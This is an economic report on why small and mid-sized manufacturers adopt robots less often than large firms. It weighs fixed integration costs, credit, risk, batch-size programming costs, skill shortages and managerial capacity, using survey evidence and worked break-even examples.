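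*Explaining the Adoption of Process Technologies in Spanish Manufacturing Firms* (Gómez and Vargas, 2008) reports that Åstebro examined a separate variable for each of the four explanations. If an explanation is true, its variable should predict adoption even among plants that are otherwise alike, and should account for some of the apparent effect of size. Åstebro found support only for the spreading of non-capital costs.

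Small plants owned by large firms also help to tell the explanations apart. A multinational could easily absorb a failed purchase at a 40-person plant and share what its other plants have learned, but the plant can spread the cost of training and reorganisation only over its own output. The plant should adopt automation as early as a large firm does if risk or shared experience is decisive, but as late as other 40-person plants if what matters most is spreading costs within the plant.

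Plant size was the main predictor of adoption. Firm size and the number of plants a firm owned also predicted adoption, but not after controlling for plant size. In its adoption behavior, a 40-person plant owned by a multinational therefore resembles a small independent manufacturer more than it resembles its parent company.

The data came from a 1993 survey, which *The Diffusion of Complementary ICTs* (Åstebro, Colombo and Seri, 2005) describes in more detail. Plant managers received a questionnaire by post, and interviewers then telephoned the plant's specialist in each technology. They asked about conditions in 1987, in 1992 and, where relevant, at the time of adoption, so the answers show what adopters were like before they had the technology. The survey covered 26 randomly chosen metalworking industries, and 330 of 1,569 plants (21%) gave usable answers.

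In a follow-up, *Sunk Costs and the Depth and Probability of Technology Adoption*, Åstebro (2004) identified the cost of learning to use the technology as an important part of the fixed cost. The learning cost is lumpy (a plant with a small output can't buy a correspondingly small amount) and sunk (a plant can't recover the money if it gives up the technology). These costs affected both whether a plant adopted a technology and how fully it used it. A plant may therefore buy CAD software and use only its basic functions because learning the rest would cost more than the plant could recover from its few designs.

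CAD is an especially useful case because it is software. Computers became much cheaper after minicomputers and personal computers arrived, and Åstebro and colleagues report that the share of plants using CAD rose from 4% in 1983 to 54% in 1993. Larger plants were still more likely to have it. Even a technology that is cheap to buy and needs no fence or conveyor can therefore favour large users if learning it takes the same effort at a plant of any size.

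Plants that already used CAD or CNC were also more likely to add the other, since a drawing made on a computer can help to program a machine tool. Of the 95 plants with both technologies and known adoption dates, 60 started with CNC, 20 started with CAD, and 15 adopted both at once. Large plants have a second advantage here because they are more likely to have the first technology already.

The test is good evidence for cost spreading, but it isn't conclusive for robots, because it covers metalworking plants about three decades ago and robots were not among the technologies. A questionnaire also measures the number of employees much more accurately than it measures an owner's fear of losing money, so the test could easily miss a real effect of risk aversion.

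Rose and Joskow, in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, partly support the replacement explanation. They studied American electric utilities and separated a utility's opportunities to adopt a new technology from its willingness to use them. Statistical models that ignore this distinction can make the effect of size look twice as large as it is. Large utilities still adopted earlier once the distinction was taken into account, so differences in opportunity explain only part of their lead.

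### Credit and risk

A small firm might have enough output to justify a robot and still be unable to pay for it. Gómez and Vargas say outsiders hesitate to finance new technology because the returns are uncertain, lenders know less about the project than the firm does, and part of the money is spent on things with little resale value, such as learning.

Integration costs raise the output a small firm needs to recover its investment, and they make a loan even harder to get. In the earlier example, a bank could repossess and sell the €50,000 robot, but it would recover little of the other €150,000, which the firm spent on programming, training and fixtures made for its own parts. A large company can borrow against its other assets or pay from its profits.

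In *Financing Constraints in the Inter Firm Diffusion of New Process Technologies*, Canepa and Stoneman (2005) used data on CNC machine tools in the United Kingdom to test whether finance affects adoption. They estimated a hazard model, which predicts the chance that a firm that has not yet adopted will do so in a given year, and concluded that financial constraints can be a significant factor in how a technology spreads.

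Gómez and Vargas tried to separate the effect of finance from that of size. They used the same Spanish survey as Koch and colleagues, with answers from 2,396 firms in 1994, 1998 and 2002, and used a firm's debts as a share of its assets to measure how hard it would be for the firm to raise money. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, this measure mattered only for robots, not for CNC or CAD.

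Their counts of users also show that the gap between smaller and larger firms was widest for robots. In 2002 the shares of firms in their sample using each technology were:

| Technology | Under 200 employees | 200 or more employees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNC machines | 42% | 65% | 1.6 |
| Computer-aided design | 31% | 53% | 1.7 |
| Robots | 17% | 52% | 3.0 |

Among the larger firms, robots were about as common as CAD, but the smaller firms were only a little over half as likely to use robots as CAD. This could be because robots cost more to install and smaller firms had less output to spread that cost over. It could also be because smaller firms could borrow enough for a software licence but not for a robotic work cell.

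The debt ratio is a weak measure of access to credit. A firm may have large debts because banks are willing to lend to it, or because it borrowed to buy a robot. The survey recorded whether firms used each technology but not when they adopted it, so the debt may have come after the purchase. Few American firms blamed a lack of capital in the Annual Business Survey, though those that had never considered a robot had no reason to seek a loan for one.

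Risk could hold back a small firm even if it had the money. Nooteboom (1993) modelled adoption as a decision in which people in the firm weigh the expected return from a successful introduction against the risk that the introduction will fail or take too long to be worthwhile. In this model, small firms lag because of the implementation risk.

The break-even example shows how much a firm could lose. Suppose it expects to make 60,000 parts a year for five years, which would leave it €10,000 ahead each year, but its only customer for the part leaves after two years. The firm has saved €120,000 and sells the robot for €25,000, leaving it €55,000 short of its original €200,000, before interest. A company with twenty such cells can expect a few to fail and cover those losses with gains from the others, but a firm with only one will either gain a little or lose several years' worth of expected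 gains.

This kind of caution may explain why small manufacturers, according to NIST, typically look for robots that pay for themselves within one or two years. To recover €200,000 in two years at €1 a part, the firm in the example would have to make 100,000 parts a year, twice the original break-even output, and to recover it in one year it would have to make 200,000. A short payback period could also reflect a shortage of cash or a rule of thumb, and large companies may use one too.

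Direct evidence on risk is hard to find for robots, but *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) offers some from American farming in the 1920s, when tractors were expensive and their returns uncertain. The study infers farmers' risk aversion in each county from the crops they planted, then compares counties within the same state to relate risk aversion in 1924 to the amount of equipment per farm in 1929. Three measures of technology adoption are consistent with risk aversion having slowed adoption.

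The study measured risk aversion years before the equipment, which avoids the problem that owning a tractor might change how much risk a farmer takes in choosing crops. However, it compares counties, not individual farms, and describes its evidence as suggestive. It makes risk a credible reason for adopting late, but it can't show how much of the gap between small and large manufacturers comes from risk.

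Of the four explanations, fixed costs have the best support, because only that explanation held up in Åstebro's comparison. Finance and risk probably also contribute, more so for robots than for cheaper technologies. The difference matters for policy because a loan helps only firms with enough output. In the example, an interest-free loan over five years would lower the yearly charge from 25% to 20% and the break-even output from 50,000 parts to 40,000. It would also help a firm that makes 60,000 parts but can't get a bank loan. A firm making 10,000 parts would lose money on the robot even with the interest-free loan.

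## Reprogramming for small and changing batches

A plant that welds 50,000 identical brackets a year programs its robot once. A workshop that makes the same number of parts in batches of 50, with a different part in each batch, may have to program its robot for 1,000 jobs. Both reach the break-even output in the earlier example, but the workshop pays a further fixed cost every time the product changes. Most of the small and mid-sized manufacturers that Berger and colleagues visited supply parts to customers in several industries and normally make many different products in small batches, which is known as high-mix, low-volume production.

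### Teaching a robot a job

Most industrial robots repeat movements that someone has stored in them. For a welding job, the usual procedure is:

1. A worker builds or adjusts the fixture, also called a jig.
2. The programmer steers the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld controller, until the torch is at the start of the seam, and saves that position. The programmer then saves the end of the seam, points along any curve, and points in the air that keep the arm clear of the clamps.
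3. For each stretch of the path, the programmer sets the speed and the tool's actions, such as when to start the arc and how fast to feed the wire.
4. The programmer runs the movements slowly without welding to check for collisions, then welds a test piece, inspects it and corrects the program.
5. When the part changes, the staff repeat every step that the change affects, often starting with the fixture.

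In the IFR's *Traditional robot programming vs AI & machine vision*, Kate Degai, the marketing chief of the robot-software company Abagy, says teaching a robot three seams on one part takes 95 minutes. Her company sells an alternative, so she has a reason to choose a slow example. She also notes that each robot manufacturer has its own programming language, so someone who can program one brand may not know how to program another.

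In a test by Perzylo and colleagues, a shop-floor worker needed 200 minutes to teach a robot 13 seams with a pendant. Rough positioning took 117 minutes and fine positioning took 23. The worker spent another 50 minutes adjusting settings because the torch had been in the wrong position, and 10 minutes recalibrating the robot after a collision. Correcting these mistakes took nearly a third of the total time, which doesn't include the fixture.

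Setting up fixtures can take hours. Engineers using conventional welding robots have to rebuild and recalibrate the jigs for each new part, and the robot sits idle while they do it, according to *Robotic welding cell makes small-batch work faster*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research-results service.

The robot also stands still while a programmer teaches it with a pendant. Offline programming avoids most of this downtime. While the robot continues its previous job, the programmer writes the new program on a computer with a 3D model of the cell, then transfers it to the robot. But the model never matches the cell exactly. The robot may stand slightly out of place, the clamps may differ from the drawing, and a part that is already partly assembled may be a little crooked. The programmer still has to test the program on the real robot and correct it with the pendant, so offline programming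 saves more of the robot's time than of the programmer's.

### The break-even batch

A batch is worth giving to the robot if the time saved on the parts exceeds the time spent on programming. If programming takes P minutes and the robot saves s minutes of work per part, the batch size n has to satisfy

n > P / s

If programming takes 90 minutes and automation saves 3 minutes per part, the firm saves time only on batches of more than 30 parts. If programming takes 7 minutes, a batch of 3 is enough to save time.

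| Parts in the batch | Minutes gained with 90 minutes of programming | Minutes gained with 7 minutes of programming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −81 | 2 |
| 20 | −30 | 53 |
| 30 | 0 | 83 |
| 100 | 210 | 293 |

The 3 minutes are an assumption, but the two programming times come from a German welding test described in Robohub's *Innovative programming software used to generate robot welding programs* (2018). Piccolo K+L Behältertechnik, which makes transport containers for the car industry, often produces batches of 20 to 100, and its workers did all the welding by hand. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation developed software that finds possible seams in a part's computer model and generates the robot's program. A welder can then check the movements in a simulation and correct them. A 3D sensor measures the real part's position and adjusts the robot's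 path, which reduces the need for exact fixtures.

The software cut programming time from 90 minutes to 7 in what Robohub calls an initial test scenario. These figures exclude the time for fixtures, test welds and inspection, as well as the price of the software and sensor. They come from the developers rather than from a firm that had used the system for a year.

These omissions matter a good deal. If fixtures and test welds take an hour per batch with either method, a thirteenfold cut in programming time only about halves the minimum batch, from 50 parts to 23.

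The formula also treats a minute of programming as costing the same as a minute of welding. Companies like Piccolo had to call in experts to program a robot for new parts. If an expert costs three times as much per hour as a welder, 90 minutes of programming costs as much as 270 minutes of welding, and the break-even batch rises from 30 parts to 90.

A firm can store a program and reuse it for repeat orders. Four orders for 10 parts of the same design need only one round of programming and together exceed the 30-part threshold, though staff may have to set up the fixture four times. Whether programming is worthwhile depends on how many parts the firm makes before the design changes, which can be more than the number in a single order.

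Two firms with the same annual output can gain very different amounts from the same robot if their batch sizes differ. A robot that saves 3 minutes on each of 10,000 parts saves 500 hours a year. If every batch is a new design that takes 90 minutes to program, a firm with batches of 100 spends 150 hours on programming and saves 350 hours overall. A firm with batches of 25 spends 600 hours on programming and would do better without the robot, even if it were free. If programming took 7 minutes per batch, the second firm would spend only 47 hours on it and save 453 hours overall, but those savings would still have to cover the robot's installed cost.

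### Factory visits in three American states

The best evidence that batch size affects real decisions comes from the MIT factory visits in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. Berger and colleagues had expected to see plenty of robots because of forecasts of mass automation. They found few, so they asked the owners why.

Many of these companies had grown quickly. They came from an earlier MIT study, which had selected them from manufacturers that doubled their revenue between 2004 and 2008. Several owners said they wanted a robot but had never won a single order large enough to justify one. A supplier to Tesla said he would have bought a robot four years earlier if he had known how much he would eventually sell to the company, but Tesla made no long-term commitment. A maker of metal roofing parts had once nearly won a big enough job and was still waiting for another.

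Waldman-Brown (2020), in *Redeployment or Robocalypse?*, analysed interviews with 21 factory owners from the Ohio part of the project. In five interviews, owners said they needed an "anchor job", one contract that would justify a new machine. One firm had bought robotic laser-welding cells because it had a large order from a car-industry supplier.

The Tesla supplier's total sales were apparently large enough for a robot, but they came in a series of orders that might have stopped at any time. An owner can only count the parts that a customer has promised to buy. Longer contracts could make robots worthwhile for some small firms without any change in technology, although the customer would then carry the risk of falling demand.

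The few companies that had robots used each one for a single operation. An Arizona company took almost seven years to work out which task its robot could do well. Its managers attributed the delay to "hubris", explaining that they had expected the robot to do more than it could. One chief executive had robots from the 1980s sitting unused in a corner of his warehouse.

Giving a robot a second task means repeating part of the integration work. The managers estimate that integration costs three times as much as the robot. In Brown's *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots*, MIT roboticist Julie Shah puts it at four to five times, which would make the robot's price only 17–20% of the total. Neither figure comes from audited accounts, and the true share must vary with the job.

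Testing and correcting a program can also be difficult. Engineers at a company that builds welding robots for smaller manufacturers told the MIT team that every robot still needed a human welding "champion" to program it and deal with faults. When shown a bad weld, the company's roboticist listed a dozen possible causes, including the wire, the metal and the temperature of the room. A programmer has to anticipate variations that an experienced welder adjusts to without much thought.

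Product variety affected what one Arizona manufacturer of force sensors automated. The company had 225 employees and about 16,000 product variants. Berger and colleagues found robots working on the sensors it made in larger numbers, while people assembled most of the others by hand under magnifying lenses.

Nearly all the companies had bought other new equipment or software in the previous five years, so a general reluctance to buy technology doesn't explain why they had so few robots. Many chose CNC machines. At one metalworking firm, the old milling machines took about 20 hours to set up for a job, while the new CNC machines often took only a few, which made smaller orders practical. Even so, Waldman-Brown reports that a skilled machinist can sometimes mill a single part by hand in less time than it takes to program a CNC machine to do it.

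### The SMErobotics project

European researchers have worked on this problem for about two decades. The EU's SMErobot project aimed to develop robots that could follow intuitive commands, share a workplace with people and be integrated quickly, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Its successor, SMErobotics, ran from January 2012 to June 2016 and cost €18.0 million, of which the EU paid €12.1 million, according to CORDIS's *The European Robotics Initiative for Strengthening the Competitiveness of SMEs in Manufacturing*. A 2015 Danish survey cited by Perzylo and colleagues found that 89% of manufacturers with fewer than 34 employees had practically no automation.

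The project's main idea was that a worker should describe the product and leave the robot's movements to the software, much as a user gives an AI agent a goal. To assemble a gearbox, for example, the worker selects surfaces on 3D models of two parts and specifies how they fit together. The software breaks the job into reusable "skills", such as picking up an object or pushing a peg into a hole until the force sensors register contact. It then plans the movements for the robot and tools in the cell. If the firm moves the job to another suitable cell, the worker doesn't have to describe it again.

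The researchers built eight demonstrators for assembly, welding and woodworking. In three of them they compared programming times, in minutes, with those for a teach pendant:

| Task | Person | Teach pendant | SMErobotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a gearbox | Robotics expert | 48 | 8 |
| Adapt the gearbox program to new part positions | Robotics expert | 23 | 0 |
| Build a wall for a wooden house | Robotics expert | 47 | 13 |
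| Weld 13 seams | Shop-floor worker | 200 | 10 |

In the welding test, locating the workpiece added 4.5 minutes to the new system's time. If the robot saved 3 minutes per part, the break-even batch would fall from about 67 parts, plus whatever the fixture required, to 5. But only two people took part in this test, the worker and a robotics expert, who needed 8.5 minutes for the same programming. The worker came encouragingly close to the expert, but one worker's result can't show how the average welder would do. Perzylo and colleagues call for more comprehensive evaluations.

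Another demonstration cell showed that fast programming isn't enough. It assembled hydraulic valve sections in 228 variants, using skills that programmers could adapt from one variant to the next. The user needed a section every 5 minutes for the cell to pay for itself, but the robot took 15 to 20 because preparing loose parts, changing tools and clamping components took so long. The team got below 5 minutes by buying dedicated screwdrivers and part feeders, some of the specialised equipment that flexible robots are supposed to make unnecessary. The cell did produce fewer rejects than manual assembly.

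In the project's publicity, CORDIS's *Cognitive robots to ramp up SME production processes* says the welding cell cut a small family firm's production time by a factor of 20 to 30. The published test found a twentyfold reduction in programming time, which is a much smaller gain than making the finished products 20 times faster. When the project ended, the partners expected to sell the welding and valve cells within twelve months and were still looking for firms to use them. Neither CORDIS nor Perzylo and colleagues report how many small firms bought one.

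### Cobots and no-code tools in 2025 and 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, North American companies ordered 1,831 cobots, 56% more than a year earlier and nearly 17% of all robots ordered. *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (O'Shei, 2026) takes these figures from the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body. Orders for robots of all kinds rose by 7.5% from car makers and by 90.4% from their component suppliers, but the figures don't separate small suppliers from multinationals.

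The worldwide statistics don't record firm size either. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, an increase of 11%, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations in the EU fell by 11%. Small firms there could still have installed more robots, since a few car plants postponing their orders could outweigh hundreds of workshops buying their first robot. The German, American and Spanish surveys that do record size stop in 2018 or earlier, before most of the newest tools were on sale, so it is unknown whether those tools have raised robot use in small firms.

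Engineers who work with small firms still describe cobots as rare in those firms. Cramer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting cobots for sheet-metal SMEs with 3D object recognition and localisation*, call adoption limited and blame technical complexity, a lack of integration expertise and uncertainty about when the investment will pay off. *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025) attributes the problem to a lack of flexible, intuitive programming software. Both papers propose a remedy for the obstacle they describe, which gives their authors some reason to emphasise it. Neither paper bases its statement on a count of firms.

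Vendors and their customers are more optimistic. Many cobots let a welder move the torch by hand to each point and save it with a button on the handle. In bbr's *Automated welding from small batches to series*, a customer says that a welder with no programming knowledge managed his first cobot welds after one day of training. But he is a satisfied user quoted in an article about the product, and the training time doesn't show how long each new part takes. Fraunhofer IPA, which develops a competing method, considers hand-guiding slow and thinks it quickly becomes uneconomic for small batches. *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) reports that cobot interfaces make it easier to start, but that even minor product changes still require significant manual adjustment.

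Newer "no-code" tools are meant to remove the teaching step. The Fraunhofer institute has worked with the manufacturers Trumpf and Lorch on a sensor that finds the seam and plans the cobot's path automatically. Fertigungstechnik's *Cobot welding without robotics expertise* (2026) reports that the partners won a European robotics award in March 2026 for research that has reached industrial use. The award is reasonable evidence that the product works outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that many small firms have bought it. Abagy says that its software reduces the 95-minute job in Degai's example to 10 minutes, and that a bridge manufacturer uses it to weld more than 50 types of part a month without employing a programmer.

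Fixtures have received less attention than programming, but the EU-funded project FIT4Weld has developed jigs that a robot can reposition by itself. The team tested the system at a furniture manufacturer, where operators liked the shorter set-up times. CORDIS reports that one metalworking company was already adopting it.

Cobots also create work, because a firm that removes the safety fence has to show that the robot can't injure the people beside it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said safety standards limit what cobots can do. Of the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective. If these limits slow the robot, it saves less time per part and needs a larger batch to recover the time spent programming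 it. In *What High-Mix, Low-Volume Automation Really Requires*, Begg (2026) reports that Jerry Perez, a manager at the robot manufacturer FANUC, accepts that cobots don't remove the engineering decisions on which an installation depends, even though his company sells them.

### Robots controlled by AI models

Robotic foundation models could do more than any programming tool to make automation worthwhile for small batches. These are AI models trained on data from many tasks and often many kinds of robot. A typical one takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bracket in the tray", and directly produces the arm's movements. If that worked reliably in a factory, switching to a new part might take only a new instruction or a short demonstration.

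*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use, such as safety, reaction speed and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in a few areas and weak elsewhere. The researchers used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements under deliberately conservative rules, and checked the results against expert opinion. The scores may be too low for models whose developers left some features undocumented, and the survey, from March 2026, will age quickly because publications in the field rose so steeply in 2025. Still, the low scores make it unlikely that these models had transformed small workshops by then.

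Another approach is to have a language model write an ordinary robot program. *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* says that safety concerns and unpredictable behaviour limit this approach's use in industry, and that words alone are a poor way to specify where objects are or which of several to pick up.

Unpredictability is especially harmful in small batches. Suppose an AI-controlled robot needs no programming and saves 3 minutes per part, but a spoiled part takes an hour to replace. One failure in a batch of 20 cancels the saving. A large plant can spend a week finding out why the robot fails and then make 100,000 good parts, whereas a workshop has usually finished the batch by the time it knows the failure rate.

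## Skilled staff and managers' time

A manufacturer that can't find welders has a reason to buy a welding robot, but also a reason not to if it can't find anyone to install, program and repair it. Surveys often record both problems as a shortage of skilled workers, although they have opposite effects on the decision to automate.

In the earlier example, a robot with an installed cost of €200,000 saved €1 per part, and the firm had to make 50,000 parts a year to break even. If welders become so scarce that the firm has to pay overtime, and the robot's saving rises to €1.25 per part, the break-even output falls to 40,000. If technicians become scarce instead and the installed cost rises to €250,000, the break-even output rises to 62,500. If both happen at once, the break-even output is 50,000 again, and a researcher who asks only whether skilled workers are hard to find will see no effect on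 robot purchases.

In a small workshop, losing one employee can cause both shortages. The person who knows enough about welding to program the robot may well be the best welder, so if that person retires, the firm has more reason to automate but is less able to do it.

### Labour shortages at German plants

The German plant survey partly separates the two shortages. In 2014 managers reported their plants' staffing problems, including a need for further training and difficulty finding skilled workers. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* includes these answers in its regressions of later robot adoption. The estimates below are percentage-point changes in the chance of adoption.

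| Plants and controls | Need for training | Skilled workers hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors, basic controls | +1.1* | −0.6 |
| All sectors, fullest controls | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Manufacturing, fullest controls | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| Outside manufacturing, fullest controls | +1.0 | −0.8* |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Across all sectors, a need for training was estimated to make adoption more likely, by an amount that is large relative to the 2.5% of plants in the sample that adopted robots. Difficulty finding skilled workers was estimated to make it slightly less likely, but neither estimate in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. Some other versions of the regression do give a significant negative effect for difficulty finding skilled workers, and it is clearest outside manufacturing. The researchers suggest that plants without skilled employees hold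 back from adopting robots because robots need such employees to work alongside them.

The training result has several possible explanations. A plant already planning to buy a robot in 2014 would have known that its staff needed training, so the plan would have created the need. Or managers who notice gaps in their employees' skills may also tend to look for new technology.

*Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) used the same survey and concluded that labour scarcity encourages automation. Its main measure is a 2016 question that asked managers to rate, from 1 to 10, how well their plant was equipped with automation and digital technology compared with others in its sector. Plants that had reported trouble finding workers in 2014 scored about 0.3 points higher, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation. Complaints about unmotivated staff, high labour costs or having too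 many employees had no such link with the score, so the result doesn't simply come from managers who complain a lot.

A plant with plenty of orders might struggle to recruit and also buy new equipment, even if the hiring trouble didn't cause the purchase. To reduce this problem, Benmelech and Zator replaced each plant's own answer with the share of other firms in its district that had trouble finding workers. Plants in districts where workers were scarcer still scored higher. The link was stronger among plants that exported at least a fifth of their output, which depend less on local demand.

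The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 2016 question covered cloud computing, online platforms and data analysis as well as robots, so a plant could rate itself a ten without owning a robot. For robots alone, Benmelech and Zator find that worker shortages encouraged use only in manufacturing and mining. The estimate for manufacturing in *Robot Adoption at German Plants* is close to zero, but its margin of error of about 2.7 points either way allows for a moderate positive effect. Its clearest negative effect is in the other sectors. Benmelech and Zator also find that firms short of workers in finance, education, health care and professional services used less digital technology, presumably because it needs skilled people to run it.

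Benmelech and Zator also found that plants short of workers added more robots from 2014 to 2018, which still conflicts with the other study. The reason may be that their count includes extra robots at plants that already had some, while the other study covers only first-time adopters. A plant with robots already employs people who can program them, so a lack of welders gives it a reason to buy another, whereas a plant without robots may lack both welders and programmers. If this is the explanation, labour shortages widen the gap between plants with and without robots. Confirming it would require separate estimates for the two groups.

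Both studies seem to use the same survey item to measure worker scarcity, so different wording probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The item doesn't record whether the missing workers would have competed with a robot or operated it.

### Why skills cost small firms more

Skills act like a fixed cost because a firm can't hire a fraction of a person. Suppose a robot technician costs €70,000 a year and each robot needs one day of the technician's time a week. Five robots would occupy the technician full-time, at €14,000 per robot. In the earlier example, that would raise the break-even output from 50,000 parts to 64,000. A firm with one robot that hired the same technician, and had no other use for those skills, would need to make 120,000 parts to break even.

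Few small firms would hire on those terms. According to Perzylo and colleagues, firms with fewer than 30 employees often have no IT department that could maintain a robot cell. They have very little administration, and their staff are almost all skilled craftsmen and product engineers. An employee therefore has to look after the robot on top of their existing job.

Small manufacturers usually train an existing employee to run new machines. For *Survivors and Startups*, Armstrong (2021) interviewed executives at more than 25 American manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees. When these companies bought a robot or an advanced CNC machine, an experienced employee learned to use it and then taught others. Some executives said the new machines were no harder to operate than the old ones. No executive reported difficulty recruiting people with advanced technical skills, though about three in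 four struggled to find machinists, welders and toolmakers.

Armstrong distinguishes a "skills gap", in which workers can't operate new technology, from a "skill shortage", in which too few people know the traditional trades, and notes that industry reports often confuse the two. The interviews support the diagnosis of a skill shortage. They are weaker evidence that technical skills don't limit adoption, because most of these companies had not bought advanced equipment and so had no reason to look for workers such as robot programmers. Ryan Kelly of the Association for Manufacturing Technology says in Aeppel's 2021 Reuters article, *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, that software has made robots easier to program but there are "not nearly enough people to do that work".

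A shortage of tradespeople can also delay automation by taking up the time of those who remain. Several of Armstrong's executives said a new recruit needs three to five years to work unaided. Experienced employees do most of the teaching on top of their own work, and they would also have to learn the new machine. One chief executive said she would like to try cobots because of the labour shortage, but her company couldn't take the risk. It had already bought an advanced Swiss machine, a purchase she considered a mistake.

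A firm can also lose the workers it has trained. A machine shop in the study ended a successful training programme because a nearby General Electric factory kept hiring its trainees at higher wages. If an employee has a 15% chance of leaving each year, a firm with one trained robot programmer has a 56% chance of losing that person within five years. If the firm has three programmers who decide independently, the chance of losing all of them in that time is 17%. A small firm could train three people for its one robot, but it would have to pay for the same training three times.

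### The manager's part

Before anyone can learn to run a robot, a manager has to decide to get one. Engineers in a large company can spend months on that decision, but in a firm of 20 people it usually falls to an owner who also prices jobs, deals with customers and hires staff. A 2015 survey of 846 manufacturers by the Danish Society of Engineers, summarised by Perzylo and colleagues, found that the main barriers to automation were a lack of time to arrange finance and change production, and gaps in knowledge and technical expertise among managers and employees.

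The society, known as IDA, returned to the subject in *Automatisering i industrien* (2018), which lists missing skills at every level of the company as a barrier, along with a lack of capital. It attributes the lack of capital partly to bank staff who don't know enough about production technology to assess a loan for it. Where that is true, the owner has to understand the robot well enough to explain it to the bank.

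A manager first has to find a job that a robot could do well. Michael Tamasi, who owns a Massachusetts manufacturer called AccuRounds, told Aeppel that he had looked at a robot for polishing metal parts. It couldn't handle their complex shape, it was slow, and a worker would still have had to load and unload it. Tamasi had recently bought a robot for another machine, so he could judge whether this one would be useful. An owner who has never had a robot may misjudge that.

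Suppliers know much more about robots than their customers do, but they also want to make a sale. Perzylo and colleagues say that one of the main obstacles for small manufacturers is that their managers can't judge what a robot system can do. Experience helps, but a firm that buys one robot in ten years gets little of it. A company that installs several a year can compare suppliers, see which ones kept their promises, and choose differently next time.

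The manager also has to put employees' knowledge into a form that a machine can use, which can take a lot of work. At a firm that makes walls for wooden houses, an experienced operator moves the saw blade more slowly as it wears down, to keep the cut clean. In a project demonstration there, Perzylo and colleagues combined measurements of sound, power use and vibration to help operators choose the right speed. Their software could then tell a blunt blade, which needs sharpening, from one that heavy use has warped. The operator had been making this judgement without instruments, and probably without a written rule.

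Such knowledge is hard to record even when everyone cooperates, because skilled workers may not be aware of everything they do. Some firms also have little time left to record it. One company in Armstrong's study had two toolmakers close to retirement, aged 63 and 73, and had just interviewed a 69-year-old as a possible replacement.

### Management practices and new technology

If managers' decisions matter this much, well-run firms should adopt automation sooner, or at least get more from what they buy. Research that Armstrong reviews, including work on car plants, supports the idea that they get more from it. As firms adapted to new technology, those that combined training, incentives and a suitable organisation of work performed better than those that used only one such practice or none.

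In Armstrong's interviews, the six companies that had avoided or overcome the usual problems with recruiting and keeping staff were far more likely than the rest to have advanced technology. One, a supplier of aircraft and ship components with 28 employees, sends production workers to trade shows and invites them to try out equipment that interests them. When it bought a laser welder and a five-axis CNC machine, it trained its existing staff and let them work out how best to use the machines. Sending workers to trade shows spreads the search for useful technology over several people, which helps when the chief executive has little time.

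Six companies are too few to show that good management leads to adoption. Armstrong thinks the technology may have come first and changed what managers expected of their workers. Advanced equipment may attract better employees. Executives who tolerate risk may also be more willing to buy machines and to give staff more freedom. Most of the companies came from a list of defence contractors, which tend to make precise parts in small quantities, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

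Good management doesn't guarantee that automation will pay, either. Another military supplier in the study set up a robotic process that made 1,000 valves a day unattended, with little waste and at a cost of $2 each. It still couldn't match Chinese prices, which its chief executive blamed on subsidised raw materials. The company went back to specialised military parts, including a $600 rubber gasket that the chief executive cut out with scissors.

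### Were Danish managers too pessimistic?

The Danish Technological Institute interviewed 825 heads of manufacturers for *Robotter i global kamp* (Sørensen, Østergaard and Pedersen, 2015). Of these, 56% thought robots could not be used in their business and 41% thought their production volume was too low. Among firms with fewer than 34 employees, 89% had almost no automation. Denmark then had the world's fifth-highest robot density in manufacturing, so almost all of these managers must have known that robots existed.

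Denmark's business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet) was more optimistic. Its 2016 analysis, *Stort automatiseringspotentiale hos små og mellemstore virksomheder*, describes large potential for automation in small and medium-sized firms and notes that falling robot prices had made the investment more attractive. But the robot itself is often only a quarter of the installed cost, so a manager who knew about the lower prices could still reasonably decline to invest.

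The answer about volume is the more believable of the two, because managers know how much they produce and many small firms do fall below the break-even output. Whether a firm can use robots at all is a technical question that many of these managers lacked the knowledge to answer.

Later purchases offer a rough test of whether managers were right to rule robots out. In August 2015, 31% of Danish manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees said they used robots. *Fremtidens teknologi i danske virksomheder* (2018), from the same institute under its Danish name, Teknologisk Institut, reports that the share had risen by half by February 2018, which would put it at about 46%. This rapid rise seems to suggest that many managers had been wrong.

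The firms that thought they couldn't use robots may not have changed their minds. If 31% of firms used robots in 2015 and another 56% thought they couldn't, about 13% neither used robots nor ruled them out. The share of users then grew by about 15 percentage points, so nearly all the new users could have come from this undecided group. This assumes that both percentages describe the same firms and that no robot user said robots were unusable. Finding out whether the sceptical firms changed their minds would require following the same firms over time.

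Larsen (2020) reports in another IDA study, *Hvor langt er danske virksomheder med industri 4.0*, that the degree of automation and digitisation in Danish manufacturing had hardly changed since 2014. Both findings can be true, because a firm that buys its first robot arm counts as a robot user even if most of its work is still manual.

A manager's caution can be hard to call a mistake, as with the Tesla supplier from the MIT factory visits. Rich Gent, whose machine shop in Cleveland has 55 employees, told Aeppel that he twice considered automating the assembly of the battery-pack fasteners he made for Tesla. In 2021 Tesla took its business elsewhere. The orders had lasted about eight years, so robots bought at the start might well have paid for themselves. But Gent couldn't have known the orders would last that long, and he doesn't regret deciding against them. He did spend $1.6 million on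 a computer-controlled cutting machine, which reduced the time per part from 38 seconds to 7, and he found another part to make on it when Tesla left.

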